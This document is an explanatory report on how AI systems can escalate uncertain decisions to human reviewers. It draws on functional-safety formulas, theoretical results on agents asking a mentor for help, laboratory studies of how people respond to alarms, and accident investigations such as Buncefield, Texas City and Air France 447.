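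Definitions helped less in real contracts, where they raised accuracy from 79% to 84% but left about half of the original errors. The contract questions are also less reliable because language models drafted the answer keys. When two models checked a sample of 20 keys, only 13 had the support of both.

A second model may not help if it lacks the same information. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Galici and colleagues object on related grounds to training a second program to find the first one's confident errors. If the second program could find those errors, its knowledge could be used to improve the first program directly, and if both lack the same fact, neither can find them. The objection is weaker when the second program has different data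 or when the first one's owner cannot change it.

### Failures that self-diagnosis misses

Safety engineers have a standard way to account for faults that a device cannot find in itself. Their field, functional safety, covers protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, and its main international standard is IEC 61508. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the device from working when needed, such as a valve sticking open. Diagnostic coverage is the share of these failures that the device's automatic self-tests detect. The rest stay hidden until someone tests the device from outside or an emergency exposes them.

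For a single device, the chance that a hidden failure will stop it from working at a random moment is roughly:

average failure probability ≈ (undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden failure is about equally likely to begin at any time between tests, so it lasts half the interval on average. The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures are rare within one interval, and that the outside test finds every hidden failure. It leaves out repair time for failures that the self-tests detect.

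Suppose dangerous failures occur 0.00001 times an hour, or about once every 11 years, and diagnostic coverage is 60%, so the undetected rate is 0.000004 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so with a yearly test the average failure probability is 0.000004 × 8,760 / 2, or about 1.75%, which means the device would fail to respond in about one emergency in 57.

Without self-tests, the figure would be 4.4%. With 90% diagnostic coverage, it would be 0.44%. With coverage kept at 60% but the device tested every month, it would be about 0.15%, so frequent outside tests can make up for weak self-diagnosis.

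The alarm in the 1,000-decision example also catches 60% of errors, and audits of the decisions it passed serve as the outside test. If a supplier changes a form and software starts misreading it with no drop in confidence, the fault will last for half an audit interval on average, provided the next audit finds it. But the formula does not give an error rate for AI decisions, because a model may have had a blind spot from its first day, and an audit that samples only a few decisions may miss it repeatedly.

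### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Several theoretical results offer guarantees for agents that decide when to ask a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. These results seem to conflict with the limits above because the agent makes that decision. The guarantees depend on assumptions about what the agent can observe, which explanations of the world it considers, and how well it can recognise an unfamiliar situation.

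*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that holds many models of how its world might work, each with a probability. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case reward across these models. A mentor chooses the action instead if every plan has a worst case of zero reward, or if the mentor could do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn model.

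"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. It also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even if the designers never described the event, provided that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise it.

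The proof considers an event that has never happened, such as a particular chemical spill. The agent's models include a copy of the true model, changed so that all reward stops forever once the spill occurs. Both models predict the same observations until then, so no evidence can rule out the copy. An agent that is pessimistic enough keeps considering the copy, so it either avoids causing the spill or lets the mentor choose.

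The agent's initial set of models must include the true one, and its range of possible mentors must include the real one. The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. The chance that it will be the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) / w, where β is the share of belief it covers and w is the probability it initially gives to the copy. If w is one in 1,000, β must be at least 99.999% to keep this bound at or below 1%. The results do not establish how soon the agent will match the mentor, and the full calculation is impractical except with very simple sets of models. The mentor could also still cause the event.

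Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have the agent compare new situations with earlier ones instead of weighing many world-models. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm, and the agent learns what is safe only by asking the mentor. They first prove that an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will, in some environments, almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. In their construction, the safe action changes between many small regions, and knowing it in one region doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. The agent cannot ask about every region, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

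Their positive result needs the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of rules that is simple enough to learn. It also needs what they call local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, and m gives the mentor's action. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can grow with distance. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.2 apart, taking the mentor's action from one situation in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

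The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and uses it to propose an action. It then finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if that situation is too far away. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't count as successful just for making the best of what remains. The agent's average shortfall in reward per step approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking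 for help.

Progress may be very slow. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on requests for help over a million steps is about 32,000 when one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 when ten numbers are needed. The agent starts with no data and has to learn about the whole range of situations by asking, so an initial set of examples could reduce these limits considerably.

The distance measure must reflect danger as well as appearance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide on an X-ray. They usually carry similar risks, but if the risk of cancer jumps above 3 mm, the measure must place them far apart. If the measure were based on colour, it would place a white dog close to white cats, and the agent would not ask for help. If it treated every small difference as important, the agent would ask all the time. The proof assumes that the agent can calculate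 these distances perfectly, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Nobody has built such a detector.

They also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. This excludes the cases of the struggling student whose prior knowledge is missing from the records and the contract whose definition is on a page the model never receives. In both cases, the input can look entirely familiar, so the agent would have no reason to ask.

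## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to alarms

An AI agent that asks for help at the right moment still depends on a person responding well. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to alarms, mostly by having volunteers run simulated control rooms and cockpits where some alarms are false and some problems set off no alarm.

### Better systems, less credible alarms

In the example of 1,000 decisions, 10% are wrong and the alarm's predictive value is 40%. Suppose the developers improve the system until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, but don't change the alarm. It still flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct decisions, which are now 6 errors and 99 correct decisions. The predictive value drops to 5.7% (6 of 105), so reviewers find an error in one of every 17 or 18 flagged cases, rather than one of every two or three.

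This is the base-rate effect. The base rate, b, is the share of all decisions that are wrong. If the alarm flags a share d of the wrong decisions and a share f of the correct ones, then:

predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

As b falls, there are fewer errors to flag but slightly more correct decisions to flag by mistake. To bring its predictive value back to 40%, the alarm would have to flag 0.9% of correct decisions instead of 10%, while still catching 60% of the errors. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

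Under the cost rule, reviewing the flagged cases is now worthwhile only if an error costs more than 17.5 times as much as a review, up from 2.5 times, even if reviewers never make a mistake. This gives people more reason to ignore the alarm. They also have more reason to relax when it is silent, because the error rate among the passed decisions has fallen from 4.7% to 0.4%.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

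*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) used the base-rate effect to test how people react to alarms of different quality. Its 256 participants played control-room operators. About six containers a minute went through an automatic quality check, which showed a green light to signal a good container and a red light to signal a faulty one. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Between containers, they did subtraction sums to order chemicals. They gained two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

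The alarm always detected 80% of faulty containers and sounded on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which produced predictive values from 10% to 90%. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the alarm's true record.

| Faulty containers | Red lights that were right | Green lights that were right | Main response to red: no check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
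|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | ignore | check | ignore |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | divided | check | check |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | divided | check | check |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | obey | check | obey |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | obey | obey | obey |

In the first experiment, 56 people had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they acted on only about 16% of alarms when the predictive value (the share of alarms that were true) was 10%, and on almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. Researchers call ignoring alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect.

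At the lower predictive values, participants on average answered alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

When both kinds of error carry the same penalty and people can't tell true alarms from false ones, answering some alarms and ignoring others is a poor policy. If 30% of alarms are right, someone who ignores them all makes the right decision 70% of the time, while someone who answers 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Ignoring alarms also left more time for the sums, and the groups with less credible alarms completed more orders. The cry-wolf effect was therefore partly a sensible reaction to the payment scheme. In a real plant, the penalties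 are rarely equal. If only 10% of alarms are right, answering every alarm becomes the better policy once a missed fault costs more than nine times as much as a needless rework.

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could call up a heat image of the container before deciding. The image always showed whether the alarm was correct, but checking it took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a predictive value of 10% but on only 87% at 90%, because they often obeyed the more credible alarms without checking. The checks left less time for orders. In the three groups with the least credible alarms, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in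 the first experiment.

People also treated the two kinds of mistake differently, although each lost them two points. When 90% of alarms were right, many participants accepted a 10% risk of a needless rework. When 10% were right, they would not accept the same risk of letting a faulty container through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made a miss feel worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following an alarm than for ignoring one.

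The third experiment, with 60 people, made each check take about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. The fourth, with another 60, added a third task, in which participants exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Without checking, they ignored most alarms at a predictive value of 10% and obeyed most at 70%. Busier participants therefore relied on how often the alarm had been right, even though they could check the evidence with a few clicks. For people reviewing AI decisions, the amount of other work may matter more than how long each case takes to check.

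### Answering alarms in proportion

When an alarm has low credibility, people can become slower to respond before they stop responding. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were right, but clearly shifted to slow responses at 25%.

Probability matching means answering alarms about as often as they are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched, and about 10% answered all of the alarms or none. When 75% of alarms are true, answering every alarm is the right decision 75% of the time, while matching is right 62.5% of the time.

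In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found much more all-or-nothing behaviour than Bliss and colleagues did, with 35 of 56 people either answering at least 90% of alarms or ignoring at least 90%. Part of the difference may come from the range of predictive values tested. Bliss and colleagues did not test values of 10% and 90%, at which matching and all-or-nothing responding are nearly the same.

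*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that, in choices for money, people keep matching even when they cannot find or exploit any pattern. Looking for a pattern in the false alarms, which would be sensible if there were one, may therefore not fully explain why people match. The paper also reports that many of those who matched rated the all-or-nothing strategy as better once someone described it to them. This suggests that an explicit rule would help where operators cannot check an alarm. Where misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to answer every alarm, as airlines already require for collision warnings.

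The evidence that people ignore alarms because they distrust them is mixed. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants how often they thought the alarms were right and how far they trusted them. Participants' estimates of how often the alarms were right predicted how often they responded, and their trust ratings added little. Trust was lowest for alarms that were right half the time, lower even than for alarms that were right only 10% of the time. The 56 participants appear to be the same people as in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, which would make this a second analysis of the same data.

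### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) proposed distinguishing compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well while it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, uses the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on and relies on the light by not worrying about ice while it is off.

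On this view, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment fits this prediction. In the three groups whose green lights were most often right, every participant left practically all green-lit containers alone, although the share of false alarms differed greatly between the groups. But changing the number of faulty containers changed both predictive values at once, and the researchers say they did not design the experiment to separate the two effects.

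Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied the two values to test the question directly. Misses did not affect compliance, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, at least in how readily people acted and how fast they responded. The effect of false alarms on reliance did not appear in people's own confidence ratings.

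False alarms may be more noticeable and damage the system's whole reputation, or people may be more nervous about silence because a miss can be dangerous. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested both explanations with 72 students who looked for a digit in a blurred picture. An aid suggested an answer, and the students could pay a small fee to look again. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and the others thought they were sorting two types of tissue. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often looked again whatever it indicated, while the tissue group did this much less. When the aid was equally accurate on both answers, students rechecked "no target" more than "target", which favours the second explanation. But the tissue group did this too, so the supposed danger cannot be the only cause.

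An alerting system can help people even when it produces more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) used a system with four false alarms for every miss, and it improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They concluded that systems prone to misses appear to be worse than systems prone to false alarms.

### Failures that set off no alarm

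Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the instruments. The system found and fixed most failures, and participants had to catch the rest. The researchers set its reliability to 87%, 98% or 99.7%. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses people caught and the longer they took to catch them. This problem persisted through three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, suggests that long experience may make people worse at monitoring very reliable systems.

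This loss of vigilance is called complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain it mainly by the need to divide attention among tasks. Looking away from instruments that almost never need checking can be reasonable, but it leaves people unprepared for the rare failure.

In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) tracked the eyes of 65 students who steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges. Each of the three ten-minute blocks had 16 engine failures. One group had no alarm. The other four groups had alarms that never sounded falsely but missed between one and five of the 16 failures.

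| Failures the alarm announced | Failures caught by person and alarm together | Implied share of the alarm's misses that people caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| no alarm | 73.2% | – |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that people dealt with every failure the alarm announced. People with the best alarm caught about a third of the failures it missed, while people without an alarm caught almost three quarters of all failures. The figure for the best alarm is based on only 39 misses across 13 people, and the differences in joint detection among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant.

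If an alarm catches a share r of failures and the person catches a share m of the rest, together they catch:

joint detection = r + (1 − r) × m

The joint result can therefore improve while the person gets worse. The weakest alarm and its users together caught 90.7% of failures. The best alarm would have caught 93.75% even if its users had caught none of the failures it missed. But a higher total may still mean more harm if the alarm misses the most harmful failures. When an AI system passes decisions without showing them to anyone, m is zero from the start.

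Eye tracking showed that students with the weakest alarm came to look at the gauges as much as those with no alarm, and that they did the extra looking while the alarm was silent. Their steering got worse over the three blocks while everyone else's improved, though all groups ended up about equal. So these students kept joint detection high by doing much of the monitoring themselves, which the detection rates alone did not show.

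Onnasch and colleagues chose the alarms' reliability levels with a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon in mind. That analysis combined 22 studies and found that joint performance rose steadily with the automation's reliability. Below about 70% reliability (margin of error 65% to 75%), people did worse than with no automation. Onnasch and colleagues did not reproduce that loss at 68.75%, but their system gave no false alarms, whereas some of the 22 studies included them.

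The 70% mark is hard to apply to an AI system because "reliability" can be measured in more than one way. The alarm in the 1,000-decision example classifies 870 decisions correctly, counting the errors it flags and the correct decisions it passes, so it is 87% reliable by that measure. An alarm that never sounded would be 90% reliable by the same measure, but it would catch no errors. Onnasch and colleagues measured reliability as the share of errors caught, which is only 60% for the alarm in the example.

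### When the combination is worse than the alarm

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. They measured how well each student told the two apart, first alone and then with an aid. Working alone, a student of average ability with no bias towards either answer would be right about 81% of the time. The study used two aids, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%.

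Students with the better aid reached the equivalent of about 84%, not significantly better than working alone. When they were told after each decision whether they had been right, they reached about 89%, still slightly lower than if they had copied the aid every time. Their performance fell to about 79% with the weaker aid, and feedback did not help.

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the job as teamwork, and felt they should contribute something themselves and also take some notice of their partner. Overconfidence might explain why people neglected good advice, but not why they followed bad advice. The researchers recommend combining a person and an aid only if the two use different information or methods, and otherwise having the better one do the task alone. In an escalation system, this would mean giving reviewers evidence that the AI did not have, since a second opinion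 on the same evidence may lower accuracy.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable a problem is instead of giving a plain yes or no. It might show yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. A model's confidence, shown beside each escalated case, gives a reviewer similar information.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of the alarm system in the simulated plant with 44 students, who could not check the containers. Every version gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the plain version, all alerts were red and 43% were right. The three-stage version split them into 16 red alerts, 88% of which were right, and 52 yellow alerts, 29% of which were right. The four-stage version divided the yellow group again, into 18 amber alerts, half of which were right, and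 34 yellow alerts, 18% of which were right.

With the plain alarm, students acted on 38 of the 68 alerts. With either graded version, they acted on all 16 red alerts. In the three-stage version, they also acted on 12 of the 52 yellow alerts. In the four-stage version, they also acted on 12 of the 18 amber alerts but only one of the 34 yellow alerts. Multiplying these counts by the share of alerts that were right gives a rough estimate of the mistakes.

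| Version | Alerts acted on | Estimated needless repairs | Estimated faults ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Three-stage | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 9 | 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found the same pattern in the students' actual decisions. Both graded versions significantly reduced needless repairs but not misses. Of the 29 faults that set off an alert in the three-stage version, about 15 set off a yellow one, which students mostly ignored. Grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the weaker alerts, where it did less harm per alert but still led students to miss faults.

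The students with four stages may also have been using only two. They responded to nearly every amber or red alert and treated yellow like green, so a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one. Adding more stages does not help with confident errors, because they do not set off an alert.

### Drivers who can see the hazard

In most of the experiments so far, people either couldn't see the answer for themselves or had to pay to look. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) studied warnings about hazards that people could see for themselves. Licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos of real near-collisions and pressed a key as soon as they could tell which side the hazard was on. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 80% of the videos had beeps. A beep half a second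 before the hazard appeared made responses about 400 milliseconds faster but lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A beep a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared still helped.

The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added videos without a hazard, so some beeps were false. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps. The false alarms may have caused a cry-wolf effect, but hazards had also become half as common, so false alarms may not be the whole reason the benefit disappeared. Drivers also located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. They could judge the road for themselves, which may be why even beeps that were right 80% of the time didn't help them, while people in the chemical plant experiment obeyed nearly all alarms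 when 70% were right. Song and Wolfe note that earlier simulator studies in which false alarms did less harm had at most eight false alarms per session, while theirs had at least 20.

### From students to operators

Most of these participants were students who had used their alarm for less than an hour. Real operators have training and years of experience, and Wiczorek and Meyer can only assume that the same basic habits apply to them. But the simulations allow a comparison that records of real work seldom offer. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the same alarm at one of five base rates, so the base rate, with the predictive values it produced, probably caused the differences in behaviour.

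The exact percentages are less likely to carry over. Responding to an alarm took a click, whereas in a plant it can mean hours of work, so the experiments may overstate how readily people obey credible alarms. Alarms also came one at a time, but plant operators sometimes face many at once. Faults were far more common than in a well-run system. Even in the group with the fewest, one container in 20 was faulty, and participants met one every few minutes. The heat image may be the least realistic part, because it always gave the right answer within seconds. A clinician who receives an uncertain diagnosis from an AI system may have no test that settles it.

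## Accident investigations and industrial alarm records

Real control rooms are harder to work in than simulated ones. An operator may be responsible for thousands of measurements, and one fault can set off dozens of alarms at once. Companies that run refineries, chemical plants and pipelines have developed detailed standards for their alarm systems, partly in response to accidents. In some of those accidents, operators received more alarms than they could handle. In others, they received none because the alarm depended on the same faulty measurement that had misled them.

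### What counts as an alarm

In these industries, an alarm is a signal that requires an operator to act, so a light showing that a pump is running normally isn't an alarm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises companies to define a response to every alarm and to set each alarm early enough for the operator to complete that response. If the level in a tank is rising by 10 cm a minute, and an operator needs six minutes to notice the alarm, find the right valve and close it, the alarm has to sound while the level is still at least 60 cm below the top.

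The main references on alarm systems are EEMUA 191, a British guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines terms and targets from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. In alarm rationalisation, a team reviews possible alarms, decides which ones operators need and records why. At an existing plant, the reason for an alarm is often unclear. The team may start with the few alarms that sound most often. A "chattering" alarm, for example, switches on and off repeatedly because a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers can stop this by setting the alarm to switch on at, for example, 80% and off only below 78%.

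The team also gives each alarm a priority, usually based on how bad the consequences could be and how soon the operator must act. This differs from the colours in the graded-alarm experiment, which showed how likely a fault was. As a guide, about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or the team has assigned the priorities badly.

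The targets for alarm rates apply to one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In practice, it starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

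At that pace, one reviewer would need 25 hours for the 150 flagged cases in the 1,000-decision example. At one minute per case, the reviewer would need two and a half hours. The IChemE Safety Centre intends its figures for large plants with central control rooms and tells other industries to adjust them. An organisation that escalates AI decisions would therefore first have to measure how long its own reviews take.

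An acceptable average alarm rate can also hide a flood. One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 144 a day, and a system that produced all 144 in a single hour would still meet the target for the average. Flood measures also only count alarms, and Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) object in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that such counts show little about whether an operator can respond to a particular critical alarm. They propose a check of about 15 minutes for each critical alarm, using 35 statements about whether the operator can notice it, keep track of it, find its cause, and plan and carry out a response. They had tried the method at only three sites and give no evidence that it improved operators' responses. Their objection still applies to an AI company that reports how many cases it escalates but not how well reviewers decide them.

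### Alarm floods

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed about five hours of disruption that began with a lightning storm. Operators received large numbers of alarms throughout. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, about 25 times the rate that marks the start of an alarm flood. Spending ten minutes on each of those alarms would have taken one person almost 46 hours.

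The operators also lacked the information they needed most. Liquid was building up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. Comparing the vessel's inflow and outflow would have exposed the problem, but the control system did not do this and the operators had not learned to. The screens showed the plant in separate sections, with no overview. Better priorities would have made the alarm list easier to use, but they could not have corrected the valve indication.

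Alarm floods happen because one fault can set off many alarms. A blocked pipe changes the pressure, temperature and level in several places, and each change can trigger its own alarm. The load therefore peaks when the plant is in trouble and the operator has least time. Escalated AI decisions can also arrive together, as they did when a power cut in 2025 led many robotaxis to request help at once. Similarly, if a supplier changes its invoice layout, the software's confidence may drop for every invoice from that supplier. A reviewer could deal with 200 such cases faster if the system grouped them as one problem.

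Too many alarms can also change what operators regard as normal. An explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers in 1998. According to Hunter and colleagues, the alarm load there was excessive and operators routinely ran the plant beyond its alarm limits. An alarm that is on during ordinary work cannot help anyone recognise an emergency, and the laboratory experiments suggest people would soon learn to ignore it.

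### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the petrol level and displayed it in the control room. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by Britain's major-hazard regulators, explains how both this gauge and a separate safety switch failed.

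At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. The gauge system's three alarms were set at successively higher levels, but all used the gauge's reading. That reading never reached the lowest alarm level, so none sounded. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 5:37. It formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

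The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, so they had no reason to look at the tank when no alarm sounded. The tank's display was also at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. This is reliance in the sense used in the experiments, but the supervisors' work practices and equipment made it hard for them not to rely on the alarms.

The pipeline's flow rate could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550,000 litres an hour, the rate before a late increase, about 1.4 million litres entered the tank between the gauge sticking and the overflow. Supervisors would have had to compare the flows in and out, because a tank's level can also hold steady when road tankers remove fuel as fast as it arrives. But they could not see the flow rate for that pipeline, because another site controlled it.

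The gauge software could have made a similar comparison. The COMAH Competent Authority found that later versions could sound an alarm if the measured level did not match the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre differs slightly, reporting that the installed system could already compare the fuel's expected movement with its measured movement, but that apparently nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912. On either account, software could have detected the stuck gauge using information that did not come from the gauge.

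The separate switch was supposed to sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves if the petrol rose too high, whatever the gauge showed. It had a test lever that a padlock had to hold in the working position. The contractors who installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and didn't fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever unsecured, either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into one. The test procedure at Buncefield could therefore disable the switch, whereas the theory section's formula for hidden failures assumes that outside tests find every fault.

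The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody established the cause. They did not log every failure, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Because the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled, each made the depot more dependent on the other.

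### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. The written procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the base, so its reading could not show how far the liquid had risen above that. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs the true level:

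| Time | Level on screen | True level |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early morning | 99% (about 9 feet) | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid flowed out of the top, through relief valves into a drum, and then out of a stack open to the air. The explosion at 1:20 p.m. killed 15 people and injured 180.

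The reading fell because the liquid was getting hotter. The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a body hanging inside a chamber. Once liquid covered that body, adding more made no difference, but heating the liquid made it less dense and reduced the buoyancy. Tests after the accident indicated that a fully covered transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with a density 0.705 times that of water. The hot liquid at the base of the tower had a relative density of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 0.55/0.705, or 78%, as the screen showed. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower had processed a different liquid.

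The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal. The transmitter's own alarm, set at 72%, sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident. Operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startup, so the alarm gave the day shift no new information.

A second alarm had its own level switch, set at about 78%, but worn and misaligned parts had probably jammed the switch. The alarm never sounded, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen. The screen read 97% when the startup resumed at 9:51 a.m., so the alarm should already have been sounding, and its silence pointed to a fault. The operators could not easily notice this because neither their training materials nor the procedure gave the alarm's setting.

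Comparing the tower's inflow and outflow would have shown that the level reading was wrong. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and almost nothing left it until 12:59 p.m. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even at that rate, the tower would have gained roughly 15,900 barrels a day, or nearly 2,000 barrels in the three hours after the restart, so it could not have been emptying. The screens showed inflow and outflow on separate pages, and the procedure did not tell the operator to calculate the balance. A glass panel for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years.

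### Air France 447: a warning that stopped during the stall

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

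The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 was correct. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never referred to it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they either thought the warning was false or took the shaking of the aircraft as a sign that it was flying too fast. Their airspeed readings had just failed, which may have made a false warning seem plausible.

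Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the aircraft's systems did not use their readings when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The earlier disagreement between speed readings had ended within about a minute, but the aircraft was now flying at such a steep angle to the air that the speed probes registered very low speeds again. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which is the right response to a stall, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back.

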